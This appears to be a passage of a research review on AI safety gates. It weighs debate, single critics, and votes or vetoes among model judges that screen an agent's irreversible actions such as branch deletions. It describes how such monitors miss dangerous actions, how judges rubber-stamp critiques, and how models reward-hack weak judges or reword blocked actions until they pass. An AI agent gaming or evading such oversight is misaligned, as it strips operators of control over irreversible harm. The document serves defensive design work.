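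The mixed arrangement may be useful for a gate. Lind and colleagues suggest it for cases where public policy calls for a constant advantage to one side, such as the defendant in a criminal trial. For irreversible actions, a gate could pair a partisan challenger with a neutral reviewer to consistently favour blocking.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The challenger in an adversarial pair objects because its role requires it to, much like a devil's advocate in a committee. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on such advocates in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, groups of four used computers to discuss compensation for a personal injury. All the participants favoured a low award. They read arguments that they thought came from the other members, but that the experimenters had written in advance. In some groups, one member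 appeared to argue for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

Participants who faced a sincere dissenter then considered both sides of the issue, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate works better when the group knows that the advocate believes the assigned case. This knowledge made no difference. The dissenter followed the same script in every condition, but participants came up with more solutions to a management problem only when nobody had asked the dissenter to play a role.

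Thoughts and solutions differ from verdicts, but other experiments support the same conclusion. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Still, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary by Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. The two kinds of dissent may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less inclined to persist with a losing course of action when their members disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

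This ranking favours a reviewer that objects only when it finds something wrong, like the critic in a proposer-critic debate. But Nemeth's explanation is partly that people treat someone who is playing a part differently because they know they can't change that person's mind. A model judge may not react this way. An operator could test this by showing a judge the same objection with and without a note that the challenger was required to object.

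Sincere disagreement has a drawback too. In Che and Kartik's model (*Opinions as Incentives*, 2009), an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision maker's has more reason to look for evidence but reveals less of what they find.

Taking a side can also distort the advocate's own judgement. Spamann (2024) found that law students overestimated the strength of their assigned side after spending 40 minutes or less on a case, and that a simple intervention did not remove the bias. Experts with a duty of impartiality are also susceptible. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* reports that forensic experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate sex offenders as more likely to reoffend than those who believed they were working for the defence. If models behave similarly, a judge should ignore how confident the defender and the challenger say they are.

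### Who should carry the burden

Criminal courts give the accused the benefit of the doubt because they treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. A gate that copied this rule would give the benefit of the doubt to the proposed action. But when an action can't be undone, wrongly approving it is usually worse than wrongly blocking it, so the defender should carry the burden of proof. If the action is easy to reverse, the challenger can carry it.

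How strict the burden of proof should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous, L the harm from allowing a dangerous action and C the harm from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when pL > (1 − p)C. With 20 dangerous calls in 10,000, p is 0.2%, so blocking an action about which nothing else is known makes sense only if L is more than 499 times C. If both sides' silence then raises the odds of danger sevenfold, as in the earlier example, L needs to be only about 71 times C. Permanently losing a colleague's work could easily be that much worse than asking the user one question, but losing a temporary file would not be.

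Unlike a lawyer, a prompted model has no pay or reputation to lose if it argues badly, which is another reason to read little into a challenger's silence. For an irreversible action, the defender should have to meet its burden of proof with positive evidence.

In Dewatripont and Tirole's economic model, advocates are useful because they investigate. Two AI models that only read the same record can add interpretations but no new facts. Giving both read-only tools, like those OpenAI's reviewer has, would bring a gate closer to the economic model. They still couldn't establish some facts, such as what the user meant. In those cases the burden of proof determines whether the action is allowed, and if the action is irreversible the gate should ask the user.

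Shin's reasoning implies that the burden should fall on the side more likely to have proof. In a gate, that is often the defender, because the agent chose the action and can usually look up what it will affect. For the branch deletion, the defender should carry the burden both because the agent has better access to the evidence and because the deletion is irreversible. These two reasons can conflict when the agent wants to run a long, unfamiliar installation script. The agent may have no way to prove the script safe, so a strict burden on the defender would block many harmless installations. Running the script first in an isolated copy of the system would make most of its effects reversible and justify a lighter burden.

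Like debate, the economic models depend on evidence that nobody can forge. Courts threaten witnesses with penalties for perjury, but a prompted model faces none, so a defender's unsupported statement should not discharge the burden. Cross-examination is not a dependable remedy. Engel cites a review that found it largely ineffective as a safeguard against mistaken eyewitnesses. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* finds, in a theoretical model, that cross-examination lowers the quality of decisions unless the court has suitable safeguards.

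Unequal resources are a smaller problem for a gate than for a court. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, by Demougin and Deffains, presents a model in which adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost than inquisitorial ones, but each side can investigate only as much as its wealth allows. A gate's operator pays for both sides and can give them equal budgets and the same model. An error-prone judge may still prefer a weak case to a strong one, so the defender of an irreversible action should have to win by a clear margin. If the same model plays both roles, the two may overlook the same danger, so a challenger's concession should not be enough to meet the defender's burden of proof.

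The burden also suggests who should go first. Beniers and colleagues note that a decision maker who is choosing between two options and leans towards the status quo can save effort by hearing the case for change first and looking for objections only if that case has some support. For an irreversible action, the defender would start, and if it had no evidence, the gate would block the action without calling the challenger. For a reversible action, the challenger would start, and the action would run unless the challenger found a problem. The order may also affect the verdict, since Engel reports that the last assessment judges hear influences them most. That would favour the challenger when the action is irreversible and the defender when it is reversible.

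## The case for a single independent critic

A gate can keep only the critic from a proposer-critic debate and have the judge read its critique before deciding. It doesn't need a defender because the proposed action and the agent's record already provide a case for allowing the action. This setup takes one more model call than a single judge, while an adversarial pair takes at least two more, plus further calls for every round of replies. If the critic's opening statement contains nearly everything useful in a debate, the remaining calls add little except cost and delay.

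### Critiques of summaries and code

In early experiments, people were the judges. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in short summaries. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and made hard to spot. Reviewers who saw the models' critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the models' help did not lead people to accept many more bad criticisms.

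McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and trained a model, CriticGPT, to find such bugs. It caught substantially more bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both real bugs and false ones.

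CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second person reviewing such answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The critic therefore found real problems that people had missed, but about three-quarters of the problems it reported made little difference to the rating. A gate that blocked an action whenever such a critic reported a problem would block many actions needlessly.

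### One critique compared with a full debate

Elasky and colleagues replaced the human judge with a weaker model and measured what each part of a proposer-critic debate contributed. Their May 2026 paper used competitive programming problems with hidden tests and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, both of which a program could grade. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must produce the exact output grid. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added competition maths.

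A strong model proposed an answer, and the same model acted as a separate critic. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the judge read the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence (consultancy), the answer with the critic's opening statement, or a full debate in which both sides also replied to each other.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because a judge that approves everything can look accurate when most answers are correct. For approvals, precision is the share of approved answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge approves. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for rejections. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every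 answer is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for approvals and zero for rejections.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
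| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The May paper covered the five pairings on puzzles and code. Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (0.14 to 0.16) in three of them and made no detectable difference in the other two. A simpler judge prompt cut the larger Qwen pairing's gain on code from 14 points to 7, mostly because the judge did better under consultancy, so 7 to 16 points is a fairer range for the three gains.

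A gate like auto mode already removes the agent's defence of its actions, so a critic should be compared with the judge alone rather than with consultancy. On that comparison, one critique helped in four of the eight pairings, by between 7 and 19 points, and changed the result by little more than 2 points at most in the other four. On maths, debate helped the gpt-oss pairing only when compared with consultancy, where the proposer's defence had misled the judge.

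Macro-F1 also doesn't show which kind of error changed. In a gate, approving a wrong answer corresponds to letting a dangerous action through. Compared with consultancy, full debate reduced wrong approvals from 16.0% to 8.7% of all cases for the larger Qwen pairing on code, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Wrong rejections changed by less than 3 percentage points.

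Compared with using the judge alone, adding a critic gives less uniform results. The larger Qwen judge approved about 64% of wrong answers to the programming problems on its own and about 30% after reading one critique, and it also rejected slightly fewer correct answers. With Opus, the critique reduced wrong rejections from about 35% of correct answers to 1%, but the judge approved about 49% of wrong answers instead of 40%. That increase is only four answers, so it may be due to chance. Still, a gate with this pattern of errors would interrupt users less without stopping more dangerous actions, even though its macro-F1 had risen by 14 points.

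### When the critique helps

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself.

In the May paper, debate succeeded in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at classifying answers. In those pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique came within 3 points of the critic's own. Debate failed in the two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge, or less than a point better. The debater models in all five pairings were better at checking answers (76 to 91% correct) than at solving the problems (60 to 74%), so that advantage was not enough for debate to succeed.

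If a judge with a critique does about as well as the critic alone, the case for using two models is weaker, and an operator could make the stronger model the single judge. Elasky and colleagues tried something close to this on code by replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model. The judge's score without a critique rose from 0.661 to 0.801, and adding a critique then raised it by less than 5 points. A separate, weaker judge may still be worthwhile if the operator has more reason to trust it, or if the critic's reasons are easier to check than the action.

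To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent work, such as tracing the code on an input. After a full debate, the judges in the three successful pairings had done such work in 91 to 100% of the reviewed verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% under consultancy, 31% after a full debate, and 16% when it read only the critic's opening. The smallest Qwen judge's rates in the same three conditions were 67%, 53% and 25%. No person checked Opus's labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

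One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The submitted program ruled out sums below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program would build a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected it. In another problem, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge replied that the program treated 0 as a special case, which it didn't, and approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

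Even the better judges may rely on the critic too much. Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and they suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping. The high checking rates don't contradict this, because they cover only verdicts the judge got right. Part of the gap in recall may arise because critics make more mistakes on harder questions.

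All these tasks had a definite right answer. In an earlier study with less clear tasks, Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that showing the judge the proposed answers without any speeches usually worked as well or better. In one coding condition, two models each proposed a solution and debated both. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. The later paper attributed debate's poor results on those coding tasks to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which allowed a critic to object truthfully to reasonable code. A request to "clean up old branches" is also ambiguous, so a critic may help a gate less than the puzzle and code results suggest.

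### What further speeches add

In the three successful pairings of the May paper, the judge gave the same verdict after a full debate as after the critic's opening alone in 94 to 99% of cases. With Opus, judging an existing answer cost about $0.43 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 with one critique and $1.55 with a full debate. The replies therefore added more than twice as much to the cost as the critique did.

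Extra text did not explain the benefit either. On code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own answer without seeing the other's. Adding the second consultant made no detectable difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller pairing's score by nearly 6 points. This preliminary result suggests that a second speaker helps only if it checks the first speaker's answer.

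Most experiments on judging text suggest that debate between judges helps little after the first round. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), second-round arguments between judges built on the same model added little new. *MADRAG* (2026), which scored student essays, found that one exchange between an advocate and a sceptic was much more stable than two. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) is a partial exception, because scores kept rising until the third round, although the first produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

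Letting the proposer reply to the critic may be more useful when answers are optimised to win the judge's approval. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* sampled 50 solutions to each problem and favoured those that a weak judge scored highest. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this selected more convincing but less accurate solutions. Adding a critic reversed the effect, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further. Replies also helped on an earlier set of ARC puzzles but hurt results on formal mathematical proofs. The main analysis used only 28 questions.

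Training produces the same kind of pressure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that the model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, but that adding a round in which the model answered the critic compensated for the judge's weakness. A gate could face a mild version of this problem if an agent can reword a blocked action and try again, because repeated attempts select for wording the judge accepts.

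### The case for an assigned challenger

A critic that is allowed to agree can stop looking for problems too soon. In the May paper, the critics' most common error was to endorse a wrong answer. Judging from the published figures, they endorsed from 22% (Gemini) to 53% (gpt-oss) of the wrong answers. In 85 to 100% of the reviewed cases of this error, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem without checking it against the task. In the branch-cleanup case, a critic might likewise accept that "old branches" includes those on the server and then check only their age. An assigned challenger has to keep looking for a reason to object, so it is more likely to question the request itself.

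Elasky and colleagues did not test such a challenger. One commenter on their June update objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that research on oversight needs to test the adversarial version. The Elasky results show that replies added little after a voluntary critique, but they do not show whether an assigned challenger would have written a better critique. Earlier evidence from Kenton and colleagues is discouraging. When they let a model choose its answer and assigned an opponent to dispute it, judges were no more accurate than under consultancy, and sometimes less so. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both sides choose freely.

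*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* offers better evidence for assigning a critic to argue against an answer. During training on maths problems, the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable as the answering model learned to exploit them. Adding the critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer, and the answering model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

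In the same experiments, a critic with no word limit won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made the critic leave out some useful detail. A gate's challenger would have the same incentive if its operator trained it to win, and the gate would then block almost everything. A challenger that is only prompted has less incentive to do this, but a word limit would still be an easy precaution.

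A gate could also combine the two roles. Saunders and colleagues required their model to critique even perfect answers, and used separate scores for whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was valid. A gate could similarly ask the critic for the strongest objection it can find, then ask whether that objection should stop the action. The judge would see both responses, so the critic would have to search for problems but would not have to present every problem as serious. The critic should search in private before writing anything for the judge. Arcadia Alignment did not let its critics reason first, and they often listed several false flaws before a real one, which made the judge less inclined to believe the real one too.

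### Testing a critic before deployment

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate. For a gate, the sample should consist of real proposed actions that people have labelled dangerous or harmless, including dangerous ones that the current gate allowed. The operator would record three verdicts on each action: the judge's alone, the critic's alone, and the judge's after reading the critique. The operator should also try the critic's model as the single judge, since that may be a simpler way to get the same result.

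The operator should compare false-negative and false-positive rates separately, because an improvement in macro-F1 like the Opus pairing's could come entirely from fewer false positives. The sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose that in 100 dangerous actions, the critique leads the judge to catch nine it had missed and miss two it had caught. The false-negative rate falls by 7 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time if the critique made no difference. The same proportions in 200 dangerous actions would be convincing.

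The operator can test whether the judge checks the critiques it reads by planting false ones. For a harmless deletion of redundant branches, the false critique would claim that one of them contains unmerged work. For a dangerous deletion, it would claim that everything is already in the main branch. A judge that has the branch listing and checks it should reject both claims. The share of verdicts that the false critiques change measures rubber-stamping. Differences in case difficulty can't explain those changes, because the judge rules on the same actions with and without the critique. If the critic is accurate but the judge fails this test, the operator can let the critic decide or require evidence that a program can check.

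The critic's false objections should be counted separately because dangerous actions are so rare. The larger Qwen critic wrongly objected to about 5% of correct programs. At that rate, if an agent made 10,000 calls and 20 were dangerous, the critic would raise about 470 false objections and at most 20 true ones. OpenAI's snapshot contained 720 actions in 10,000 that would leave the sandbox. Using the critic only for those would reduce the false objections to about 34, few enough for the judge to examine each one carefully.

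## Majority votes and vetoes

An operator can combine separate verdicts from two models with a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or a veto rule, without showing either model the other's reasoning. The judges then can't persuade each other to abandon a correct verdict. They can also work at the same time, so the agent waits only for the slowest of them. Whether they do better together than one judge alone depends mostly on how often they are wrong about the same actions.

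### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind majority voting in 1785. It applies when an odd number of voters choose between two verdicts, each is equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and among nine, 90%.

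The gain from majority voting comes from the voters' independence. If they all erred on the same cases, the majority would be wrong as often as any one of them.

The theorem reverses when each voter is right less than half the time, and adding voters then makes the majority less accurate. A judge that is accurate overall can still be wrong more than half the time on one kind of action. Auto mode, for instance, let through 77% of the unauthorised branch deletions in the test by Ji and colleagues. Three judges with that miss rate and independent errors would let through 87% under a majority vote and 46% under a veto rule.

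### Two judges and 10,000 actions

In the earlier example, 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. If each judge has auto mode's March rates of 17% false negatives and 0.4% false positives, one judge misses about 3.4 dangerous actions and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones. These inputs are only illustrative.

Under a veto rule, a dangerous action gets through only if both judges miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.17², or 2.9%, so the pair misses about 0.6 of the 20 dangerous actions. But each judge wrongly blocks about 40 harmless actions, and the two sets almost never overlap, so the pair wrongly blocks about 80. If blocking instead requires both judges' votes, either judge can let a dangerous action through, so the pair misses about 6.2 of the 20 and wrongly blocks almost no harmless actions.

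Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same cases. When each judge misses a dangerous action with probability p, both miss it with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p).

With r at 0.21, this comes to 5.9%, and the veto rule's misses double to about 1.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average r of 0.21 among ten model judges. Those judges chose the better of two replies, so 0.21 is only a guess for judges in a gate.

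With three judges, the result also depends on how the shared errors arise. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* both assume that cases vary in difficulty, so that every judge is more likely to err on some cases than on others. Under their assumption, which gives difficulty a beta distribution, all three judges miss a dangerous action with probability

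p × [p + r(1 − p)] × [p + r(2 − p)] / (1 + r).

That is 2.7% when r is 0.21, compared with 0.5% for independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested the assumption on juries made of repeated samples from one model. Predictions based on it were within 2 percentage points of the juries' actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

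In the table, each cell gives the number of dangerous actions missed, followed by the number of harmless actions wrongly blocked.

| Rule | r = 0 | r = 0.21 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.4 / 40 | 3.4 / 40 | 3.4 / 40 |
| Two judges, one vote blocks | 0.6 / 80 | 1.2 / 71 | 2.2 / 57 |
| Two judges, both must block | 6.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 9 | 4.6 / 22 |
| Three judges, majority | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.4 / 20 | 3.2 / 35 |
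| Three judges, one vote blocks | 0.1 / 119 | 0.5 / 97 | 1.7 / 69 |

A majority vote of three judges makes fewer errors of both kinds than one judge, but the advantage nearly disappears when the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.56. Correlation matters most for rare errors. When two judges must both vote to block an action, a correlation of 0.21 leads to about 50 times as many wrongful blocks as there would be with independent judges, who would hardly ever block the same harmless action by chance.

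At that correlation, adding a second judge with a veto prevents 2.2 misses and causes 31 more wrongful blocks. Leaving aside the cost of the extra calls, the second judge is worth adding if missing a dangerous action does more than about 14 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. The extra calls nearly double the cost of checking, because the second judge has to read every action the first allows, which is almost all of them. If both judges must vote to block, the second reads only the 57 or so actions that the first voted to block.

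An operator could also reduce misses by making one judge stricter. At the error rates of auto mode's first stage, one judge would miss 1.3 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 850 harmless ones. Two judges with a veto and a correlation of 0.21 would miss about as many dangerous actions but wrongly block only 71 harmless ones. This comparison may overstate the veto's advantage, because auto mode's first stage answers without reasoning and a strict judge that reasoned might do better.

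### How many judges a panel is worth

The average of n independent votes has one nth of the variance of a single vote. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this approaches 1/r. With r at 0.21, no panel is worth five independent judges, however large it is.

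Hossain and colleagues built their ten judges from five open-weight models, each with two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs of replies with trusted labels, the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs. These three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. Any two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Although the three came from different developers, they were not noticeably less alike than models from one developer.

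The errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of weaker open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the effective number does not predict a majority's accuracy. The average correlation can also mislead, because it may fall when a few judges share a weakness, even as the majority becomes less reliable.

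*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a more discouraging result with nine models from seven families. On the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

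Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their votes were independent. When all nine real judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. A unanimous vote to allow an irreversible action would therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panels and the simulated ones.

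Two features of the study make panels look worse than they might in a gate. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" are departures from a narrow human majority. Kohli also used the answers to identify the best judge. An operator without labelled actions would not know which judge to keep, and a panel at least avoids picking a bad one.

Sampling one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs of replies. The error correlation between samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

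Giving copies of one model different instructions sometimes makes their errors less correlated. *More Debate, Same Evidence* had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat act as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and decide whether evidence supported a claim. The correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors was 0.29 on one set of Wikipedia claims and 0.38 on scientific claims. On a set of four-part claims it was 0.98, because the copies rejected nearly everything. The correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors was high on every set, at 0.67 to 0.93. Opposed roles may therefore be useful in a gate even if the two models never argue.

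The sceptic in that panel had a veto, but the software counted the majority first, so the advocate and the expert could outvote the sceptic before the veto applied. A gate's software has to check for a veto before it counts votes.

### What a vote can draw on

Panels do much better on some tasks where the models work out an answer for themselves. Liu had four models from different developers solve each problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among twelve solutions written by one of them. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among the twelve solutions and 30.0% for asking a model to score them. In a separate comparison, four different models beat 32 samples from one model, so the advantage did not come from using more samples.

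The method works because wrong answers to a maths problem vary widely, while right answers are the same. A gate's judges choose only between "allow" and "block", so any two that are wrong about an action agree with each other. Liu found a similar effect when there were fewer possible answers. All the models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions in a ten-option multiple-choice test, but on none of the competition questions. An operator might recover some of the benefit by asking each judge to list what a command would change, then treating different lists as a reason to block. In the branch-cleanup case, one judge might list only local branches and another the colleague's branches on the server.

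### Vetoes over lenient judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed et al., 2025) tested voting rules on judges that approve too readily. Fourteen models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and experts labelled part of it as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, as expected from Condorcet's theorem when voters are usually wrong about such cases. When four of the fourteen votes were enough to reject, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and 4.5% of the valid feedback.

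The four-vote rule still let through 69% of the invalid feedback. One of the fourteen judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, though it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. An operator who cared mainly about not letting invalid feedback through would have done better with that judge alone. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four partly from the experts' labels, in order to estimate how much feedback was valid. A gate would therefore need its own labelled actions and probably a lower threshold.

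A veto is especially useful when judges have to search a long text. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked panels of models to find the faulty steps in solutions to hard maths problems. The jurors often flagged different steps, so a majority vote found only 38 to 63% of the faulty ones. Treating a step as faulty if any juror flagged it captured most of the benefit of having a jury. The same should hold for a gate that checks a long installation script, where one judge may notice a dangerous line that the others overlook. But about 42% of the steps in the main test were faulty, so false alarms did much less damage than they would in a gate where 0.2% of actions are dangerous.

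### Voting compared with discussion

Models that discuss a question use more calls than models that only vote, and each call processes more text. A comparison of the two methods is fair only if the voting models get the same amount of compute or perform better with less.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) is the best-known comparison of voting and discussion. Five copies of a model answered a question, then read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. No copy was assigned a side. Averaged over seven tests, a vote on the first answers scored 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.8% for the best form of discussion and 72.1% for one model alone. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Voting took five model calls per question, and two rounds of discussion added ten more.

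Voting's average lead with Qwen came entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five tests, two rounds of discussion beat voting by one to three percentage points on four and tied with it on one. The test most like a judge's work was labelling which of two replies people preferred. With both models, some forms of discussion also beat voting on that test, though no method got far above 50%.

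Choi and colleagues also proved a theorem about why discussion might not help. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When an agent hears a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight. If the agents start with the same beliefs, the peer is as likely as the listener to give the right answer, so on average the listener's confidence in the right answer stays the same. The theorem assumes that agents count answers without examining the reasons for them, so it does not cover a judge that tests a critic's claim, as the better judges did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

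*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that three agents in discussion over three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tests. Discussion corrected errors, especially in teams of different models, which overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities. But discussion lost its advantage when compared with a vote among nine independent samples, which used the same number of responses, and the vote won by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also compared voting and debate under the same compute limit, and found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

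Most of those tests had models answer questions, but *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges. The judges were given the correct answer and marked students' answers right or wrong. The best three-judge vote was about 89.6% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. When three judges criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, accuracy fell in every arrangement. The discussions had the larger compute budget, so a shortage of compute can't explain the drop.

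Debate between two judges produced much larger changes in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Pairing a weak judge with a strong one raised accuracy on LLMBar by 24 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But one such pair, Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, finished at 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% with far less compute. Pairs of strong judges and pairs from the same family gained between 0.5 and 5 points. Some of these gains may be spurious, because the software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first reply and did not count how often this happened. The experiment also did not compare debate with a vote that used the same amount of compute.

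In *Reasoning Jury*, discussion did somewhat better than the simple rule of accepting every flagged step as faulty, winning in four of six panels and losing in two. The jurors argued about the faults they had found, under a moderator that was not shown the maths. For a panel of three, discussion took 2,173 calls over 200 solutions, while collecting the jurors' separate findings took 600. Wang and colleagues also tried having one more model read and merge all the findings. This took 800 calls and scored 80.3 on a 100-point scale that balances missed faults against false alarms, compared with 82.3 for discussion. They did not test whether the simple rule would have matched discussion with more jurors.

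Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how consistent judges' verdicts were, which is easier to check than accuracy. Panels were 2 to 15% more consistent than their best member, while debate usually made judges less consistent. The panels combined different models and the debates used copies of a single model, so the results don't directly compare voting with debate.

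*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for discussion at a matched budget. In the study, models looked for errors in another model's work. When two models had to argue for opposite verdicts, as in an adversarial pair, they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Four of six pairs lost 14 to 45 points on a scale that gives extra weight to finding errors. Debaters misdescribed the task's requirements and overstated their confidence. One of the two models also served as the judge, so a separate judge might have done better.

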